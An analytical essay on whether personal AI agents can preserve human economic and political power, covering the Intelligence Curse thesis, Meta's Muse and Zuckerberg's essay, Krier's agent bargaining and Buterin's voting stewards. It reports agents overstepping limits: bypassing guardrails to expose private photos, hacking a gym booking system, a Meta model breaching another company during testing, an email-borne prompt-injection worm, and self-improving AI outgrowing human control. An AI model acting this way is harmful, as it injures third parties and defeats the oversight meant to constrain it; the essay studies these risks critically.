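The proposal works best if agents go on needing their owners. The main reason to expect this comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that a central planner can't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, give the example of someone who keeps hearing neighbours say they would like a coffee shop, which a very clever corporation may miss. A central AI would need cameras, microphones and spies everywhere to find this out, and people tend to resist being watched. Drago and Laine also think language models drift towards a bland average of the internet, which leaves room for a model trained on one person's knowledge.

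*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 essay from Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, develops the same idea and cites Drago and Laine. It accepts that AI can work without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no information is hidden. Running a shop is different because the shopkeeper learns from her customers every day and keeps changing her mind about what to sell. Toyota, a leader in automated manufacturing, brought expert craftsmen back onto the line in 2014 because it wanted people who knew enough to teach the machines.

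Hayek's argument is good against a single AI that plans for everybody, but it is much less relevant to whether people need to hold the dispersed knowledge themselves. A million shops could each have an AI that watches the customers, tries new displays and sets the prices, and these AIs would use local knowledge very well without any shopkeepers. Toyota's craftsmen also taught the machines, but that is reassuring only while the machines have more to learn.

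### How long people stay useful

In April 2025 *The Intelligence Curse* estimated that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and almost nine for year-long ones. The estimate used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length, in human time, at which an AI system's success rate falls to a given level. In early 2025 that task length was doubling about every seven months.

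Progress has been faster since then. In May 2026 METR's figure at 80 per cent reliability was about 3 hours, and several recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. A working month of 167 hours is nearly 56 times as long as 3 hours. Reaching it takes

log₂(167 / 3) ≈ 5.8 doublings,

or about 23 months. That points to April 2028, where Drago and Laine's estimate pointed to early 2032. Since they didn't say how many hours they meant by a month, the table also gives the result for a full calendar month.

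| Length of task | Time from May 2026, doubling every 4 months | Time from May 2026, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 23 months | 41 months |
| Calendar month (730 hours) | 32 months | 55 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 38 months | 66 months |

Even the slowest estimate for a month falls in December 2030, more than a year before Drago and Laine's. Their conclusion in 2025 was more cautious than the seven-year extrapolation, claiming only "at least a few years" of human advantage. Under the faster trend, that conclusion is still about right, but the extrapolation is badly wrong.

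The calculation has serious limits. It extends a trend from 3 hours to 167, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are also well defined and need little background, and Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer with vague work that depends on context. At 80 per cent reliability, one task in five still fails, and somebody has to identify the failures. Thinking Machines object that the measure covers only what AI can do alone and ignores what people and machines can do together, which Drago and Laine want to preserve. Some workers, though, may be replaceable sooner than the monthly figure suggests. A call-centre worker's tasks last ten minutes, so an employer doesn't need a machine that can work alone for a month to replace him.

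### What the person adds once the agent has learned

Suppose the lawyer's agent has read all her letters and listened to all her calls for five years, and can usually predict what she would do. She still picks up things that it doesn't, such as courthouse gossip about a judge. But each new source of data she gives the agent shrinks this advantage, and she has a reason to give it more because the agent then earns more. Some clients will want to deal with a person, and the law may require a licensed human's signature. Drago and Laine expect people to move towards delegating, owning and deciding what is worth doing, with some work left in relationships and perhaps in dealing with the legal system.

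Deciding what is worth doing is the most secure of these, because nobody else can decide what the lawyer wants from her life. But clients pay her to win their cases, and having her own wants doesn't help her do that.

Training the agent may even weaken her position. While her experience was only in her head, an employer who wanted it had to keep her. Once it is in a model's weights, someone can copy it, steal it or claim to own it. A firm that owns the model can dismiss her and keep much of what made her worth employing. If she owns the model, it is valuable to her as long as no general model does the same work better.

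Drago and Laine write that human augmentation is not "an infinitely durable fix", but they reject the view that only permanent solutions are worth pursuing. They argue that a society that reaches the next stage as a democracy will know more and may have very capable AI to help it. This is a sensible defence of buying time, but it depends on how much time is bought. They warn that the curse will be much worse if a society both recognises full automation and goes through it within one election cycle, and twenty-three months is less than half of an American presidential term.

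### Coups, extinction and citizens' assemblies

Some critics think Drago and Laine chose the wrong danger. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that AI able to automate the whole economy could also make weapons, so an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill people before unemployment became the main problem. Drago and Laine replied that they expect AI to keep improving past that point and had devoted part of their plan to catastrophes. They added that if humanity avoids early extinction, it will regret having had nobody working on the balance of power.

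Another commenter thought that an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying would take control from people well before slow economic pressure did. Drago and Laine replied that economic pressure works faster when technology changes quickly, that a crisis can bring on its effects suddenly, and that leaders who anticipate those effects may act early. They added that coups become easier once people have no economic role. The commenter pointed out that speed, crises and clever planning would help a plotter at least as much. The commenter's argument about timing is stronger, because a coup requires only one group to succeed, while the curse requires many organisations to change how they behave. That is a reason to put more effort into guarding against coups, but it does little to show that a society that avoids them can ignore the loss of work.

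Antoine Vergne accepts the diagnosis but finds the *democratise* part too conventional. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* he argues that elections and legislatures are too slow for AI and too exposed to lobbying, and proposes standing assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. His main example is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members produced 149 proposals over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020. He says that more than 60 per cent of these are now policy, though the figure depends on how one counts proposals that the government weakened. For AI, he proposes separate juries on safety, rights and the economic transition, and another to settle conflicts between them. Members could use open-source assistants to translate expert evidence and look for counterarguments.

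Choosing members by lot makes it harder for a company to cultivate them years in advance. But the French convention could only make proposals, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could easily ignore an assembly. Drago and Laine had already argued in *The Intelligence Curse* that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, for similar reasons. Vergne improves on their account of how people might decide things together but doesn't explain why the powerful would obey those decisions.

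### Workshop Labs and the customised model

Drago and Laine announced in April 2025 that they would tune language models to individuals, and they are attempting this through their company, Workshop Labs. The company describes a product called Garden, in which a model is meant to learn a user's voice, style and areas of knowledge from personal data the user supplies, and to stay up to date through new emails, documents and calendar events. The company promises complete privacy.

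Privacy matters more for Garden than for most products because using Garden involves uploading valuable know-how, which Drago advises individuals to guard carefully in The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* (2026), a podcast episode from 1 January. The Cognitive Revolution expected a public launch within months of that episode. In late 2026, most public information about Garden still comes from the company's description. A useful test would compare what people earn with Garden against what they earn with an ordinary assistant that can search the same emails.

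Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in 2025, is pursuing a related idea with far more money. It argues that users' values have to be trained into the weights, because a prompt changes only a model's surface behaviour and not its deeper habits. In July 2026 it released the weights of a model, described in Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), so that people could customise it. It also runs a service called Tinker for retraining models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company doesn't claim to have the strongest model and is betting that businesses will prefer one they can customise.

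When the customers are businesses, the AI's principal is often an employer. Thinking Machines wants AI to work with people rather than replace them, and a firm that trains a model on its staff's expertise may well use it that way. But the firm owns the model and, by Drago and Laine's own argument, is likely to replace its staff once the model works better without them.

Individuals would also struggle to run these models themselves. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and would need about 490 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, roughly twenty times the memory on Buterin's graphics chip. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion parameters and would need about 300 gigabytes. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company launched it in November 2026 only through Tinker and planned to publish the weights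 a week later if outside safety testing was complete.

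## Meta: personal superintelligence supplied by one company

Few people could run a model of Inkling's size at home, but Meta can run one for them. It has billions of daily users and expects to invest more than $130 billion in chips and other infrastructure in 2026, as Reuters reporter Paul notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to give each of those users a personal agent.

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter that Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025, argued that everyone should have a superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, that helps them reach their goals and become the person they want to be. He wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. Each person's system would know them deeply, partly through glasses that capture what they see and hear. He contrasted this plan with that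 of others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on a dole. He did not explain who would pay for the personal systems or what they would refuse to do.

He gave fuller answers in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words dated 10 August 2026. Its central claim is that safety comes from a balance of power in which individuals hold most of the superintelligence.

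### One supplier for people who disagree

Zuckerberg argues that because people's values and interests conflict, a single superintelligence would have to put some values above others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He would instead give each person an agent that shares their goals, within legal and safety limits. He defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". The agents would compete and check one another, as would several AI companies whose models have different values. His example of the wrong approach is an unnamed leading model that refused to help write to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

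Zuckerberg is right that no AI could give both parents sole custody of the same children, but neither could two loyal agents. A court has to settle the dispute, and the losing parent may still accept that the decision was fair. Zuckerberg has shown that a single AI could not please everybody, but this leaves open whether it could follow the kind of fair principles Gabriel has in mind.

Zuckerberg's description of other companies is also too simple, since OpenAI already instructs its models, in its published rules, to help plan a tobacco business without moralising. Meta itself sets the limits for its agents and trains the models they run on. Zuckerberg also wants the world's leading AI systems to "encode our values", meaning American and democratic ones. A user abroad with different values would therefore have an agent that is supposed to follow the user's goals and also encode someone else's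 values.

### What Muse does, costs and collects

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain and Australia in November. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Each Muse has its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud. A separate program called Sentinel allows or blocks its actions, and Muse must ask its user before sending an email or buying anything. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and users can inspect a record of what it has done.

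Meta says it does not share Muse conversations or the data on the virtual computer with its advertising systems. However, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use what people ask its models unless they opt out.

| Zuckerberg's plan in August 2026 | Muse in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Free versions for billions of people | A free tier, so far in a few countries |
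| An auction for people who want more computing power | Fixed plans at $20 and $100 a month |
| A private mode closed even to Meta | Promised in September for later in the year |

In October, Meta offered a newer and more capable model, Muse Wonder, to people on the two paid plans, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Model With Paid Plans* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), published in November, did not mention the private mode.

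Muse carries no advertising. Zuckerberg told Meta's developer conference in September that he expects to profit from a small fee on transactions, and another executive said Meta might charge a fee when Muse saves people money. International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* says merchants would reportedly pay the transaction fees. A fee on savings would reward Meta for finding users better deals, while a fee from merchants would reward it for every sale, including those the user would have been better off without.

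Muse is still far from superintelligent. Paul saw internal posts by Meta employees who tested it in the days before launch. One found it so useful for arranging a honeymoon that it became "the third participant". Another reported that after a request to identify toys at a child's birthday party, an agent got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private photos. A third asked Muse to watch for scarce tickets, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Meta did not comment on these incidents. Vishal Shah, a vice president, said Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake.

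### Intimacy and advertising

Zuckerberg writes that his agent monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and helps him bake with his daughter by planning the recipes, ordering the ingredients and making suggestions while they bake. Sherry Turkle, who founded a research group on technology and the self at MIT, asked what the AI was doing "that a loving father couldn't do". She told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, that Zuckerberg wants to delegate things other people savour.

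Zuckerberg says such an agent frees up time for the things people enjoy. That argument is good for ordering flour but weaker for advice during the baking, which is presumably the part the user enjoys. An agent that follows its user's wishes will join in whenever he wants it to, even if he would later wish he had baked without it.

Osmonbekov also thinks Meta will struggle to sell such an intimate product because its main business is advertising. In 2018 the company acknowledged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Meta did not respond to her request for comment. A month later, it promised to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, which addresses part of the concern, but the promise covers only Muse. In August, Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that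 Meta's privacy policy let it use data shared through a different AI app to train models and target advertisements.

### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has much more skill and money.

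This works only if the lawyers are about equally good, and Zuckerberg's auction would not make them so. In an ordinary auction for computing power, bidders might all pay the same price per unit but would buy different amounts. A trader who expects to make $10,000 from an hour of computing can outbid a father who has $50 to spend on his custody case. Zuckerberg says the capacity would go to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but an auction measures value by what people are able to pay. Meta's fixed plans already create a smaller version of this inequality, since Muse Wonder is available to a mother who pays $20 a month but not to a father on the free tier.

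How much the inequality matters depends on how much extra computing power helps. Suppose the custody case is evenly balanced and the mother's assistant has ten times the computing power of the father's. In a simple model, her odds of winning are 10<sup>*r*</sup> to 1, where *r* measures how much extra computing power helps. She wins 91 per cent of such cases if *r* is 1, 64 per cent if *r* is 0.25, and half if *r* is 0. A dispute over a rental deposit probably has a low *r* because any good lawyer will quickly find all the arguments. A case that depends on searching millions of company documents may have a high *r*.

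Comparison with today gives Zuckerberg some support, because many people now have no lawyer at all, and a capable free assistant could put them on a much more equal footing with an opponent who has a good one. But elsewhere in the essay he relies on a high *r* when he repeats his 2024 argument that the authorities' greater computing power will keep bad actors in check. If so, greater computing power should also give a large company an advantage over a customer who sues it.

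The auction also weakens Zuckerberg's reply to people who fear for their jobs. Drago and Laine expect AI to make workers unnecessary, while he predicts more employment over time, partly because he thinks limited computing power would be better used for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs. But his auction would favour the highest bidder, and an employer could bid almost $60,000 for the computing power to replace a worker who earns that much. Someone with a promising invention may have no money until it sells. Investors could lend her the money, and Zuckerberg may turn out to be right if inventions are valuable enough.

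### A cybersecurity expert for everyone

Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to fix the flaws. He points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because many people can look for its weaknesses, and he expects that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

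The argument is good for systems that somebody maintains, but much weaker for a hospital with one overworked technician or an old router whose owner has forgotten about it. As with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, defenders can have a fix ready and still be too late.

Personal agents may also be vulnerable to worms, malicious programs that spread by copying themselves. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that agents such as Muse, linked by email and shared documents, have the ingredients a worm needs. An email with hidden instructions might make one agent forward it to its user's contacts, whose agents would then do the same. Shared flaws of the kind Bostrom described would help the worm spread. Muse has to ask before it sends an email, which should slow a worm down, but Meta executives acknowledged to Axios that users may come to approve requests by reflex.

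In the short run, Zuckerberg wants other safeguards alongside wide distribution. AI companies would give the American government unfinished versions of new models, and engineers to help use them, so that it can repair critical systems before the public release. For biological and chemical weapons, he favours controls on physical materials and faster development of cures, and would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for such cases is risky because the first could be an epidemic. Early access for the government has a clearer benefit, but it gives the state the strongest AI before any citizen has it, which is awkward in a plan partly meant to prevent government tyranny.

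### Why adoption does not prove loyalty

Zuckerberg expects mass adoption to settle whether the agents are aligned. He argues that people won't give an agent their private details unless they trust it, and that they won't trust one that acts against their interests. He says that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

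This treats trust as proof of loyalty, but users withdraw trust only over betrayals they notice. A user will probably notice if her private photos appear where they shouldn't, but if she asks for a pushchair, she is unlikely to notice that the agent left out a better one than those it showed her.

Muse has several opportunities for that kind of hidden disloyalty when it helps people shop. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file for Muse that the outlet State of Brand had reported. The instructions limited Muse to comparing three web stores per request and allowed checkout inside the chat only for items in Meta's own catalogue. Preferring well-known merchants may protect people from fraud, but it also keeps cheaper, unknown ones out of the comparison.

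Since 24 November, Walmart has chosen which of its products Muse can consider. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* notes that Walmart has not disclosed how it ranks them or whether any are paid placements. Its writer had also tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on product lists that included an obviously fake bargain. The models bought it 65 per cent of the time when it was listed first and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. The test did not include Muse, and nothing here shows that Muse cheats anyone. But if Muse is similarly sensitive to order, Walmart could influence what people buy without their noticing or trusting Muse less.

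People also adopt products they distrust. Muse reached the top of Apple's download chart in September, the same month that Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Meta still has billions of daily users after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Wide use helps expose faults, and Meta pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws. But a good record so far is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would behave once it could get away with more.

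Adoption is even weaker evidence about how agents treat people other than their users. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* argues that Zuckerberg ignores harmful uses. It gives the example of an Australian who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings. Such an agent could become very popular with its users, and if everyone at the gym had one, the places would go to the users whose agents were best at hacking.

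### A mode closed even to Meta

Zuckerberg promises a "fully private mode" in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see a user's information or give others access to it. He compares it to WhatsApp, whose servers can deliver messages without reading them, but a model has to read a request to answer it. Meta plans to solve this by encrypting the agent's whole virtual computer with a key that only the user holds. Its Meta AI app already has a related feature, Incognito Mode, which processes chats in a secure environment that Meta can't access.

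This would greatly reduce what Meta could learn about its users, but also limit its ability to detect misuse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that separate models and classifiers inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, both to control dangerous uses and to catch attacks. These checks might still work inside the private environment and refuse a request for help with a nerve agent. But without any report from inside that environment, Meta couldn't connect the request with similar ones from twenty other accounts. It would also be harder for Meta to discover new tricks that got past its classifiers. Meta has said that it monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive.

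Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems. A company can't do much of this if it can't read the conversations, and he does not explain how the proposal fits with a private mode. A private mode also would not guarantee that the assistant is loyal to its user, since Meta would still train the model, write its instructions and choose its commercial partners.

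### The problem of self-improving AI

Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious difficulty. Once AI systems can improve themselves, any company that doesn't let its system devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's hardware. His solution is for Meta, other AI companies and cloud providers to build enough capacity to keep up with self-improvement and still commit the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

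His example shows why a majority of the hardware isn't enough. Suppose self-improving AI has a share *f* of the hardware and becomes *m* times as efficient as the rest. Its share of effective capacity, meaning hardware multiplied by efficiency, is

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*).

If *f* is 10 per cent and *m* is 100, this is 10 / (10 + 0.9), or about 92 per cent. People would direct 90 per cent of the hardware but only about 8 per cent of the effective capacity.

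| Hardware share of self-improving AI | Effective share if 2 times as efficient | If 10 times | If 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |

If self-improving AI is 100 times as efficient, people keep a majority only when it has less than 1/101 of the hardware, or just under 1 per cent. That share is too small to be the substantial amount Zuckerberg thinks a company needs to stay competitive.

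People could still keep their majority if companies passed the improvements on to everyone's agents. With equal efficiency on both sides, the shares would return to 90 and 10 per cent, so the outcome depends on how quickly companies share the improvements. Suppose efficiency doubles every month and people's agents receive each improvement *k* months late. A self-improving system with a tenth of the hardware would overtake them if 2<sup>*k*</sup> exceeded 9, which corresponds to a delay of a little over three months. If efficiency doubled only once a year, people could keep their majority with a delay of up to about three years.

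Zuckerberg says rivals copy innovations within months, which would help to keep the delay in releasing them short. He also says that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, which gives a company a reason to keep improvements to itself. He thinks the most dangerous scenario for human control is one in which companies train powerful models and don't release them. But a promise to release improvements quickly would leave less time to check whether they were safe.

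An AI system's power depends on money, equipment and people willing to deal with it, as well as effective computing capacity. The factor of 100 is an illustration and may never be reached. But Zuckerberg's hardware plan does not guarantee that people will direct the significant majority of intelligence, which is the standard he set himself.

The standard matters because Zuckerberg is fairly relaxed about a self-improving system's goals. He writes that such a system is by definition advancing its own goals, which seems wrong, because engineers could set a goal for it and have it improve only in ways that serve that goal. He asks companies to watch these systems carefully and adjust if they see harmful behaviour, but he thinks imperfectly aligned goals need not be harmful while the balance favours people. He would therefore let companies run systems that might be unaligned and give those systems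 the means to grow fastest, whereas Christiano worried that unaligned systems might slowly outgrow everyone else.

### Who checks the supplier

On 5 August 2026, five days before the essay, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm, that had given the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, from an unnamed source, that it changed the victim's internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. Meta said it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During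 Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

The incident shows that Meta and a specialist firm failed to contain a model well short of superintelligence, from the same family as the one that powers Muse. It happened in a hacking test and not in a personal agent, so it is not evidence that Muse would betray its user. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg's partial answer, in his essay, is that many competing systems would keep one another in check. Competition may limit what a rogue system can eventually achieve, but it did not protect the company that Meta's model broke into.

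Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Under his plan, Meta's independent board approves the safety criteria for releasing models and reviews whether each release meets them. He acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. He holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. The board's new powers, as he describes them, cover only releases, not the price of computing power, the merchants that Muse favours, or the resources that a self-improving system receives inside the company.

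Users may therefore depend most on being able to leave. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but wants as much competition as possible. He thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed, even fully open ones. On the day the essay appeared, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. Someone who switched to it from Muse would no longer need Meta's servers, but would have to teach it again what Muse had learned about them and find another way to connect it to shops and email.

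## Personal agents that bargain and vote for their owners

Meta's Muse can argue over a phone bill, but it gives its user no more say in the rules phone companies follow. Some writers want personal agents to take over part of the rule-making too. The agents of everyone affected by a decision would bargain over it or vote on it, leaving less for a council or ministry to decide.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argues for giving each person an AI advocate that knows their circumstances and negotiates for them. He prefers this to having a central authority manage advanced AI, which he thinks people too quickly assume is necessary. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

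### A late-night venue and its neighbours

Krier builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. When one person's activity harms others, as a factory's smoke harms the people next door, governments usually respond with a ban, a tax or a permit. Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, the parties could make a deal that benefited them all. The obstacle is *transaction costs*, the effort of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

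Suppose a music venue would earn its owner an extra 300 a night by staying open late. Its 40 neighbours have a right to quiet, but each would accept 5 a night to put up with the noise. Negotiating costs 10 per neighbour if people do it, but might cost only 0.05 if agents do.

| Per night | People negotiate | Agents negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the owner | 300 | 300 |
| Harm to 40 neighbours at 5 each | −200 | −200 |
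| Cost of negotiating | −400 | −2 |
| Net gain | −300 | 98 |

The deal is worth making whenever negotiation costs less than 2.50 per neighbour. When people negotiate for themselves, the deal fails, even though everyone could have gained from it, and the council's closing time stays in place.

These figures assume a new negotiation every night. If one agreement lasted a year, the neighbours could negotiate it themselves, because a surplus of 100 a night would repay the 400 in four nights. Agents are therefore most useful where the right terms keep changing, as they do in most of Krier's examples. A delivery lorry's agent would see a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would pay it or take another route. If a woman in labour needed to get to hospital, her neighbours' agents would immediately drop their prices to clear the road.

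*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that agents will cut transaction costs dramatically, but notes that users will weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Obadia (2026) based a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funding agency, on the same hope of lower transaction costs.

### Neighbours who hold out

Even when agents negotiate easily, a deal can fail. If 39 neighbours settle for 5 each, the owner has 105 left, and the last neighbour can ask for nearly all of it. If two neighbours make such demands, the deal collapses.

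Krier's remedy is a bargaining club in which each neighbour privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that neighbours then do best by reporting honestly, since an inflated figure may prevent a deal and everyone gets the same price. That is right only if nobody's own figure can change the price. Suppose the owner offers 6 each and the club accepts if nobody's minimum is higher. A neighbour who would take 5 gains nothing by claiming 7. But if the club sets the price at the highest minimum entered, her claim of 7 raises everyone's payment to 7, and the owner still accepts the total bill of 280.

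A fixed offer can make an affordable deal fail. A parent with a newborn may need 20 a night and would block the deal at 6, although the owner could pay her 20 and the others 5 each for a total of only 215. Paying people different amounts would solve this but would give everyone a reason to exaggerate how much they need.

Krier would also charge people who name extravagant prices, for instance by taxing them on the value they claim. A group that vetoes a project would have to compensate the wider public for the loss. This would discourage holdouts but also weaken the right they are using, because neighbours who must pay whenever they insist on quiet no longer fully own the right to it.

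### Agents that vote

Krier doesn't want money to decide everything, so his agents would switch between bargaining, where willingness to pay counts, and democratic decisions, where each person has an equal vote. He suggests bargaining for delivery routes and voting for the character of a neighbourhood. Either method could plausibly apply to the venue. It stays open under bargaining but may well close by 40 to 1 in a vote, so whoever chooses the method largely decides the outcome.

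In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors warn that people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Their worry is close to Drago and Laine's, but they apply it to culture as well as to states and markets. One remedy they suggest is AI delegates that would advocate faithfully for people's interests and keep up with faster institutions. Such a delegate could read a long bill overnight and object before the consultation closed, which few citizens can do.

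Legislators would still need a reason to listen. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some friction is useful because overcoming it shows how much a person cares, and that AI already lets job applicants send out tailored CVs in bulk. A million objections that took no effort to write may likewise influence a legislator less than a thousand letters that each took an evening to write.

Buterin's proposal of February 2026 is more specific and concerns DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose members vote online on shared funds and rules. Rodrigues (2026) reports that members face thousands of decisions, few take part, and many delegate their votes to people who hold many tokens. A month earlier, Buterin had observed that weekly votes attract excited participation for the first month and less and less after that, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different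 and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*.

He would give each member a personal AI model, or "steward", that learns from their past votes, writing and conversations and votes for them. When it is unclear what the owner would want, the steward explains the issue and asks before voting. Cryptography would hide each person's vote to make bribery and coercion harder. He rejects the idea of AI becoming the government, and presents the stewards as a way for members to keep votes they now give away.

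A steward that asks its owner when it is unsure can avoid some mistakes, but not those it makes confidently. How much those mistakes affect a vote depends on whether the stewards share them. Suppose 10,000 members have one vote each and 52 per cent support a proposal. If every steward has a separate 10 per cent chance of misreading its owner, the errors nearly cancel, and the proposal passes with about 51.6 per cent. Now suppose the stewards all run on one model that misreads 10 per cent of supporters but only 2 per cent of opponents. Support falls to 47.8 per cent and the proposal fails, even though these stewards read their owners correctly about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in the first case. A member who checked only her own steward's record would not notice the bias.

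### Returning the vote to the person

The BeTrueCore project, which has designed but not built a rival voting system, objects to the whole approach. In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, it accepts Buterin's diagnosis but argues that people should express their values directly rather than have a machine interpret them. In its system, members would vote in private, AI systems would have read-only access, and results would stay hidden until a fixed hour so that no one could follow the crowd.

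The post is a weak source because it promotes its own design and draws on contested claims that world events disturb random number generators. The system would also require participants to make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours, even though it was meant to address people's lack of time. Votes would be unequal because the system would weight them by a score for the quality of each person's ethical judgements.

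The objection is stronger than the case for the design, because a person who has to vote may read the arguments, talk to other members and change her mind, whereas a steward working from her record can only extend what she thought before. This matters little for routine payments to a contractor, but a good deal when an organisation faces a question that none of its members has considered, which is also when the record is least informative. Members could reserve such votes for themselves, and Rodrigues reports that stewards would flag critical issues for human review, but the steward would decide which issues are critical.

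### When one side has the stronger agent

All these schemes need agents that serve their owners about equally well. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute site, which published Krier's essay, doubted that they would, and thought that a world of contracts for everything might favour the rich because they would have better agents. Krier relies largely on competition, arguing that when switching is nearly free, people will quickly identify and abandon agents that exploit them. Three experiments are relevant to this question.

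Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over real electronic goods, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other, for up to 30 rounds. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was given an estimate of the wholesale cost, and only the buyer was told its budget. To measure the financial cost of a mismatch in model strength, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and examined 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

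When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer got about 6 per cent off the retail price. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2 per cent more than buyers with DeepSeek-R1, while sellers with weaker agents received 7 to 14 per cent less than sellers with DeepSeek-R1. Those sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage than their prices. For example, if a dealer paid $20,000 for a car and would have sold it for $25,000, a 14 per cent lower price cuts the profit from $5,000 to $1,500.

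Some agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its buyer's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early on and then paid more than the retail price. Across all models, agents with the largest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. Letting an agent see a large bank balance could therefore cost its owner money. Zhu and colleagues worry particularly about shoppers who use small models on their own devices against merchants who use large ones in the cloud. Buterin's local assistant would put its user in that position. The experiment had no human owners, so it did not test whether people would notice that their agents had got them a worse deal.

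Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University tested a whole market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An agent searched, asked questions and paid for each customer, and another agent answered for each business. They scored each purchase by

customer's gain = *V* × *F* − *P*,

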